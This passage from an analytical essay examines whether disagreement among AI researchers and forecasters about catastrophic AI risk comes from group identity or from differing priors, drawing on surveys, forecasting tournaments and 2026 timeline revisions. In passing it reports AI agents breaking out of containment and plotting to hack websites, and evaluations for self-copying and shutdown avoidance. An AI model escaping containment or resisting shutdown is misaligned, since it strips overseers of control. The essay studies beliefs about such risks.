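| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17 | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

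The safety researchers' answers differ from those of academics and people in industry, who mostly agree with each other. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered.

Field identifies two clusters of belief, AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". In the first, people who considered the risks overstated also tended to think that AIs will be tools without goals, that humans can always turn them off, and that building AGI soon would be good. In the second, people expected advanced AIs to try to preserve themselves and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe.

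However, the analysis grouped statements, not people, so the same correlations would appear whether experts fell into two camps or were spread along a single scale with most near the middle. The single scale seems more likely, because most averages outside the safety group are close to 3. Also, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both.

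### Who knows the safety literature

Field also asked how familiar participants were with four terms from AI safety and four from machine learning. One of the safety terms was "instrumental convergence", the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal is.

The paper's abstract is wrong to say that only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That figure counts only those who said they knew the term "well" or "a fair amount". Another 16% knew it a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. So had an unknown share of the remaining 63%, because a table in the paper groups those who had never heard of the term with those who had only heard of it.

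People who were less familiar with the safety terms were less concerned. Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than humans, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence also tended to believe less strongly that catastrophic risks are overstated (a correlation of −0.23).

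This relation is weak and accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. A few safety researchers could have produced much of it. Going by the published averages, these researchers were about 1.4 standard deviations less inclined than other participants to call the risks overstated. If they were also 1.5 standard deviations more familiar with the term, seven of them in a sample of this size would produce a correlation of roughly −0.15, even if familiarity and the belief were unrelated among everyone else.

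Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this version of the knowledge-deficit account has a serious weakness, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary of AI safety than people who think the subject is misguided. Someone who knows the technical terms of homeopathy is probably more likely than average to believe in it, but that doesn't show that learning the terms would persuade doubters.

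The results also depend on which terms are tested. The most concerned participants were slightly less familiar than others with machine-learning concepts. A researcher who tested only those concepts might conclude that concern comes from ignorance. Many AI researchers seem to believe something like this. In the AI Impacts survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

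### The reading passages

An experiment within Field's survey could have shown whether learning about AI safety changes minds. Each participant read one of four randomly chosen texts and then rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts warned about future technology:

- an explanation of the alignment problem (how to make AI reliably pursue human values) by Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook
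- an essay by the technologist Bill Joy that mostly discusses dangers from other technologies
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner

The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk and served as a comparison.

Participants became slightly more concerned after reading, but the changes were not statistically significant and differed little between texts. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Field interprets the small changes as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews and may be defensive about them. But only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. Reading one short excerpt also doesn't make someone familiar with a field. The experiment therefore doesn't support the idea that unfamiliarity causes skepticism,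 but it gives little reason to reject it either.

### Whether this is knowledge-linked polarization

Field's results do not show that polarization grows with knowledge, because a single slope relating concern to familiarity can't show whether a gap between groups widens as familiarity rises. The two clusters can't serve as the groups because Field defined them partly by how worried people are, so they would differ in concern regardless of what their members knew.

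In the AI Impacts survey, people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about them. This difference doesn't establish that thinking about the subject raises people's estimates. Grace and colleagues point out, about a similar comparison, that people may think more about the subject because they are concerned.

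General experience in AI research has little relation to concern about catastrophic risk. The share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance was 58% overall, 56% among those with more than 10,000 citations, and 48% among those with at least 20 years in their field. But these shares could be similar even if equal numbers of researchers became more and less concerned as they gained experience, as in the strong form of polarization.

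### The missing study

To settle the question, a study would need a group marker fixed in advance, a neutral test of knowledge, and a sample large enough to estimate the interaction between group and knowledge.

The marker used to group researchers should not depend on their views about AI risk. Membership in the AI safety community does, because people join it partly out of concern. Political ideology is a better marker. Bao and others measured it in a survey of 2,352 AI scientists that O'Donovan and colleagues describe, but that survey asked about AI's risks and benefits in general. Another option is the region where someone went to college, since few people choose it because of their views on AI. In the AI Impacts survey, the median extinction risk was 10% among people who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in Europe or North America. Researchers could already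 check whether this gap is wider among people who have thought more about AI, although those people don't necessarily know more about it.

The best way to study how the research community itself affects its members' views on catastrophic risk would be to survey doctoral students when they start and again several years later. Researchers could then compare students who joined safety groups with students who started with similar views but went elsewhere.

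The knowledge test should use questions whose answers both worried and unworried experts accept. Kahan's climate test balanced alarming facts with reassuring ones, and an AI test could likewise draw half its questions from findings that suggest danger and half from findings that suggest safety. It should cover both machine learning and safety research, and measure what people know instead of how familiar they feel with the subject.

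The researchers would also have to decide how to measure the gap. Percentage points can mislead when, for example, two groups start with different priors and then learn the same evidence, which both consider four times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't.

| | Low knowledge | High knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 50% |
| Group B | 1% | 3.9% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19 | 46 |
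| Group A's odds divided by group B's | 25 | 25 |

The gap more than doubles in percentage points, although the groups agree completely about what the evidence means. The ratio of their odds stays the same, so an analysis in log-odds, which turns this ratio into a difference, would show no interaction. It would show one only if the groups learned different things or interpreted the evidence differently.

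Such a study would need a large sample. Suppose the relation between knowledge and concern differs between two groups by 0.2 standard deviations of concern for each standard deviation of knowledge. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require roughly 800 people if the groups are equally large, and about 2,200 if one group makes up a tenth of the sample. Field's survey was far too small, but a survey the size of AI Impacts' would be large enough if all respondents were asked these questions.

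### Whether AI risk is a badge among researchers

Some signs suggest that positions on AI risk have become what Kahan calls badges of group membership. Field writes that people arguing online call each other "doomers" and "accelerationists", and Dietterich used the first label to criticize a questionnaire. Scientific American reports that critics distrusted the AI Impacts survey partly because some of its funding came from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied, "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something." Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, a field that focuses more on present harms such as discrimination.

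These disputes could come from people protecting their identities, but they could also be rational divergence, since distrusting a survey because of its funders can be an ordinary judgment about how reliable a source is.

AI researchers' views on catastrophic risk do not seem to divide by type of employer. In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both academia and industry. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (Karanam) reports that about the same share of each group named existential risk as their main worry. People in industry were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, but that is an opinion about the public, not an estimate of the danger.

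Beliefs about AGI divide researchers more clearly. Among those who considered AGI inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the control of AI as their main worry and 2% named hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%. This difference need not come from group loyalty, since anyone who doubts AGI will arrive has a good reason not to worry about what it might do.

Most researchers also hold mixed views, which fits poorly with the idea of a field split into two loyal camps. In the AI Impacts survey, 64% thought that both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes were possible. The largest group in Bao's survey, 41% of the scientists, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Even the safety leaders at the 2026 summit disagreed widely, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 14% to 50%. If a view on AI risk is a sign of group loyalty, it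 probably matters most in that way to a vocal minority. In 2023, only 10% of AI Impacts' respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

Different ways of thinking could explain much of the remaining division. Field borrows a distinction between an engineering approach, which starts from the problems of existing systems, and a philosophical approach, which asks what very advanced systems would do. People trained in each approach would start from different priors, as ecologists and economists do. Researchers could test whether loyalty also contributes to the division by asking AI scientists what their colleagues would think of them if they doubled or halved their estimate of the risk.

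### Party and AI in the American public

Americans do not yet seem as politically divided over AI as they are over the climate. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* compared how a national sample of adults saw AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general between 2023 and 2025. People had the lowest opinion of AI scientists, mainly because they thought AI research was having unintended consequences. But according to ScienceBlog's *Americans trust AI scientists less than climate experts*, political ideology explained only 2% to 7% of the variation in opinions of AI scientists, compared with 31% for climate science and 17% to 20% for science in general.

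This makes AI look more like GM food than like climate change, with plenty of public unease but no clear party positions. If the badge condition is correct, knowing more about AI should not yet push liberals and conservatives far apart. The comparison is indirect, however, because people can distrust AI scientists for many reasons besides fear of catastrophe.

A better study would ask Americans how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, record their party and test their knowledge of AI. It would be most useful if done before the parties take sides, which may happen soon. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a survey about AI's effects on jobs and prices. If the parties later divided over AI risk, repeating the study would show whether the gap opened first among the people who knew most about AI, as the gap early in the COVID-19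 pandemic seemed to open first among people with the highest verbal ability.

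## Whether AI forecasters and researchers change their minds as evidence arrives

To see whether people respond to evidence, researchers have to question them before and after they learn something new. If AI researchers are protecting an identity, they should resist evidence their side doesn't want. If they disagree because of different priors, they should change their minds when events settle a question they had said in advance was important.

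### The 2022 persuasion tournament

The first large attempt to change people's opinions on AI risk relied on argument rather than events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the risks to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. Some were experts on these subjects, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part in four stages, with rewards for accuracy and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

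The median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki reports medians of 3% for experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk. Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this hard to reconcile with participants updating by Bayes' rule. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, since they didn't risk being embarrassed soon by a wrong forecast for 2100. In support, they report that people who were very worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long term but not for the short term. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

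Neither observation is strong evidence of bias. Someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI surpasses humans would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for the century. People whose colleagues share their worries could overestimate how common those worries are without wanting to.

The lack of movement could also have been reasonable, because an argument that people have already heard gives them no new evidence. They did learn that capable people had considered the same arguments and disagreed, which should usually shift their views at least a little. But each side had a reason to discount the other's judgment, since the superforecasters had not specialized in AI and the experts had no comparable record of accurate predictions.

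The format may not have helped. In comments on the announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback, and another commenter wondered whether strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. According to one comment, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

### Searching for cruxes

The institute's next project gave a smaller group more time to talk. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people skeptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts, recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that funded the project.

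The participants read, wrote and held video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The table shows each group's median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.10% | 25% |
| After | 0.12% | 20% |

The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points but by only about 8% in log-odds. If each group had weighted the other's opinion equally with its own, averaging the two in log-odds, both would have ended up near 1.8%. Many participants also said their estimates changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard during the project.

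Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the result, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well. One reader objected that the skeptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, which was that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right.

Such stubbornness also occurs outside AI. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers who had worked with their scientific opponents reported whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% said beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

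The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their estimates the most. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an independent organization that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups.

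This seems surprisingly little, but a question can matter to both sides without bringing them together. In this made-up example, the skeptic puts the chance that the tests will find dangerous abilities at 10%, and the concerned person puts it at 50%.

| | Now | Dangerous abilities found | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.12% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Concerned person | 20% | 25% | 15% |
| Gap in percentage points | 19.9 | 24 | 15 |

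If the tests find dangerous abilities, the skeptic's estimate of the risk becomes eight times as high, yet the gap between the two people's estimates grows in percentage points. Both have responded sensibly to the same evidence, but a researcher who looked only at the gap would wrongly conclude that they had ignored it.

### What the two groups disagreed about

The disagreement was mostly about what would happen after people built powerful AI. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 (a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned). But their median estimates of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future were 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics.

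The skeptics and the concerned group were also closer on a broader question about the next thousand years. The skeptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. The skeptics spread this risk over the whole period, while the concerned group expected most of it before 2100.

In reaching these answers, the skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, which the skeptics distrusted. This looks a lot like rational divergence, with each side forming its prior from different past cases.

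One reader fairly objected that if the concerned participants trust long theoretical arguments only when the subject is AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Researchers could check by asking the same people to judge equally long arguments on other subjects.

Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Learning from well-informed peers can be rational, but someone protecting an identity would also wait for the group to change its mind before changing their own.

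The skeptics said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would persuade them, although theory had not. The METR question is therefore a good test. Once it is settled, the institute could ask the same 22 people for new estimates and compare the actual changes with those they predicted in 2023.

### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute has already scored short-term forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The table shows the probabilities they had given to what happened.

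| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than one result. One result would favor the experts' forecasts by between 2 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the results were independent.

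Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and neither group did better than simply predicting that nothing would change. The experts were more wrong about green hydrogen, for example. They predicted that a kilogram would cost $3.50 in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Part of the experts' advantage on AI might therefore come from a habit of expecting technology to advance quickly, although different experts probably specialized in AI and hydrogen.

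Forecasting accuracy was unrelated to how much long-term risk people saw. This gives neither side much support, because many of the questions had nothing to do with AI, and accurately predicting the price of hydrogen, for example, is weak evidence that someone can judge whether AI will cause extinction.

A later survey, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, scored forecasts from 421 people. Three-quarters of them gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans would lead to an extremely bad outcome. Their median forecasts of test scores were mostly close. For example, they predicted 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on effects outside the laboratory. They expected three AI companies to have $16 billion in combined annualized revenue, but the real figure was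 $30.4 billion, and they overestimated how worried the public would be.

People who expected such AI by 2030 were no more accurate than people who expected it later. One reason is that forecasters who predict the same test scores can disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a coauthor of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a cofounder of the company Mechanize. Erdil has argued that full automation is decades away, partly because AI may score well on tests without being close to doing real jobs. If both expected the same scores, even impressive results can't settle their argument.

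### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI, which began in 2025, lets researchers follow individuals over time. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked panelists how much AI would affect society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and the rise of humans is level 10. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups fell by about half, from 0.36 to 0.17.

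The group that had expected less from AI moved further, which is what should happen if people with different priors see the same evidence and agree about which way it points. But most people moved only a little. About three-quarters stayed within one point of their first answer, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than that.

By spring 2026, the superforecasters on the panel expected slightly faster progress than the experts did. Their median year for artificial general intelligence was 2047, compared with 2050 for the experts. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had been the more doubtful group. Different people took part in the two projects, so this doesn't prove that individuals changed their minds, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that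 superforecasters stay skeptical whatever the evidence.

The first of these questions is poorly worded because it asked when most panelists would agree that such AI existed, not when it would exist. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticizes the same kind of wording in another of the panel's questions and argues that many respondents probably misread that question.

### The revisions of late 2026

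Some well-known forecasters changed their estimates sharply in November 2026, after METR examined AI development inside Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, and that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI helping with the research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within a week in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a description of AI taking over AI research in that year. All of them now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

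The size of this change isn't a sign of poor reasoning, because in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. Suppose someone is 80% confident in a model that gives an event a 4% chance, and 20% confident in a rival that gives it a 40% chance. If the event happens, their confidence in the first model should fall to 29%. Lifland and colleagues likewise concluded that something was wrong with their model, though they could not establish what.

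But the new evidence supported the scenario that had made the group famous, so accepting it did not threaten their reputation. February 2026 brought a harder test. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario with events and reported that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure later raised to 75%. Because the group published this unflattering grade itself, it was probably not just defending its best-known work. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated software engineering from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported almost no change.

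The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel became less skeptical of rapid AI progress. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) recalls expecting, earlier in the year, that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027, citing AI's progress in fields where a computer can check the answer, several months of debate, and METR's findings. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes having spent a year and a half as one of the main people arguing that weak learning abilities made AI less productive.

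Patel had a reputational reason to stick to that argument, so the change is some evidence that Patel was responding to the facts. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a dramatic change of mind can also attract an audience.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks these revisions went in the right direction but came months late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving. If he is right, the forecasters had been underreacting. People who use all their evidence should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision.

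The delay can reasonably be defended, however, as ordinary caution about which sources to trust. AI companies benefit when investors believe that progress is fast, so a cautious person might give their statements little weight and trust METR more. Mowshowitz also worries that some people have now gone too far, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%.

Erdil has stayed more skeptical about speed. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) summarizes a debate in which Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both said this difference was not huge. Their odds differ by a factor of about four or a little more, compared with a factor of about 200 between the two groups' final estimates of catastrophe in the 2023 collaboration.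 Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, so the two still disagree about the long run.

### When AI arrives and whether it is dangerous

Most of these revisions concern when powerful AI will arrive. Someone can come to expect it ten years sooner without becoming more afraid of it. In the 2023 collaboration, the groups agreed almost exactly on the chance of powerful AI by 2100 but disagreed about how dangerous it would be.

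People who change their timelines should change their risk estimates only to the extent that they think faster progress is more dangerous. The expert panel's median risk estimates were 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who accepted those medians and raised their probability of rapid progress from 20% to 40% should raise their risk estimate from 3.6% to 5.2%. Someone who thought AI was equally safe at any speed shouldn't change their estimate.

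In their debate, Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how well future AIs, more numerous and capable than people, would treat humans, and about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. Knowing when superintelligence will arrive would not settle either question.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is a clearer case of someone who became more worried about AI itself. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that 20 years ago, many computer scientists considered an AI takeover in their lifetimes a fantasy. They said they would start to worry if AI agents broke out of containment and plotted together to hack websites, or if AI solved major mathematical problems. Aaronson writes that both have now happened, and criticizes colleagues who respond by naming some new achievement as the real reason to worry.

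This is close to the test that rational divergence calls for, but it relies on Aaronson's memory of what people used to say, and a skeptic who never made such a promise hasn't broken one. A skeptic who did make one might since have learned that an AI can solve a famous problem without having goals of its own. That would be a good reason to treat the achievement as weaker evidence, but it is more convincing if the skeptic gives it before the achievement.

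The same standard applies to people who are worried about AI. Under Bayes' rule, if seeing an AI resist shutdown should raise their estimate of the risk, then careful tests that find no resistance should lower it, at least slightly. The concerned participants in 2023 accepted this, saying they would be less worried if years passed without AI developing the dangerous abilities on their list.

Downward revisions of risk are rarer in these cases. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% during the collaboration. Some panelists also lowered their forecasts of AI's impact, but impact is not the same as risk. In November 2026, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano estimated a 50% chance that things end disastrously if developers continue as fast as they can (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*). A single estimate can't show whether he has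 become more or less worried.

### Money, reputation and past statements

Financial interest, like group loyalty, could bias opinions about AI risk. Employees of AI companies receive salaries and often own shares, which are worth more if AI will soon be powerful but less if governments or customers decide that it is too dangerous. Employees therefore have a financial incentive to believe in short timelines and low risk, a combination that group loyalty would not obviously produce.

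The evidence on timelines is mixed. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) found that experts expected much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies did. Those leaders have a lot to gain from optimism, but they also see unreleased models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences among forecasts by panelists from industry, universities and policy organizations. If salaries strongly biased forecasts, the industry panelists should have differed from the others. On risk, AI Impacts found the same median estimate in industry and academia.

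People who worry about AI have interests too. Safety researchers depend on funders who take the danger seriously, and would find it harder to raise money if the danger turned out to be small. In the 2023 collaboration, the funder's own staff helped choose the concerned participants. This could have brought in people whose careers depended on the issue, though it doesn't mean that anyone changed an estimate to please the funder.

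A reader of the collaboration's results suggested that a sense of importance and meaning could also bias people who are worried about AI. If AI safety researchers are right, they could be among the most important people in history, whereas a superforecaster would lose little by raising an estimate from 0.1% to 2%. This seems partly right, but superforecasters also have a reputation for caution to protect, and academics who have publicly mocked fears of AI would be embarrassed to start sharing them.

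Past statements can tie people to either side, so a public reversal is informative. Reversals are easy to overcount, though, because people are more likely to write essays about changing their minds than about not changing them.

### Worried employees at AI companies

In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Withholding the models or stopping training would probably cost these employees money, which makes their beliefs harder to explain as a product of financial interest.

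This is good evidence that pay doesn't determine what everyone at these companies believes. The employees have also seen tests that outsiders haven't, so they may disagree with skeptics elsewhere simply because they have more information.

Little more than that can be inferred. Axios wrote "many" without giving a percentage, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a journalist. Believing that a particular model is unsafe to release is also different from believing that AI will probably cause extinction. The financial interest isn't entirely one-sided either, since a serious accident could ruin a company, and a reputation for building dangerously powerful models might impress investors.

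Group loyalty could also lead employees to beliefs that go against their financial interests. If most of an employee's colleagues and friends are worried about AI, expressing worry may be the easiest way to fit in. Some people probably joined these companies because they were already concerned about safety, in which case their jobs did not produce the belief. And although some employees hold beliefs that go against their financial interests, this doesn't show that those who consider the models safe believe so because of money.

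Researchers could learn more by recording the same employees' estimates of the risk before and after events that change their financial stake, such as receiving shares, selling them or leaving the company. If estimates rose soon after employees sold their shares, with no new evidence about AI in between, that would suggest that their financial stake had been lowering their estimates.
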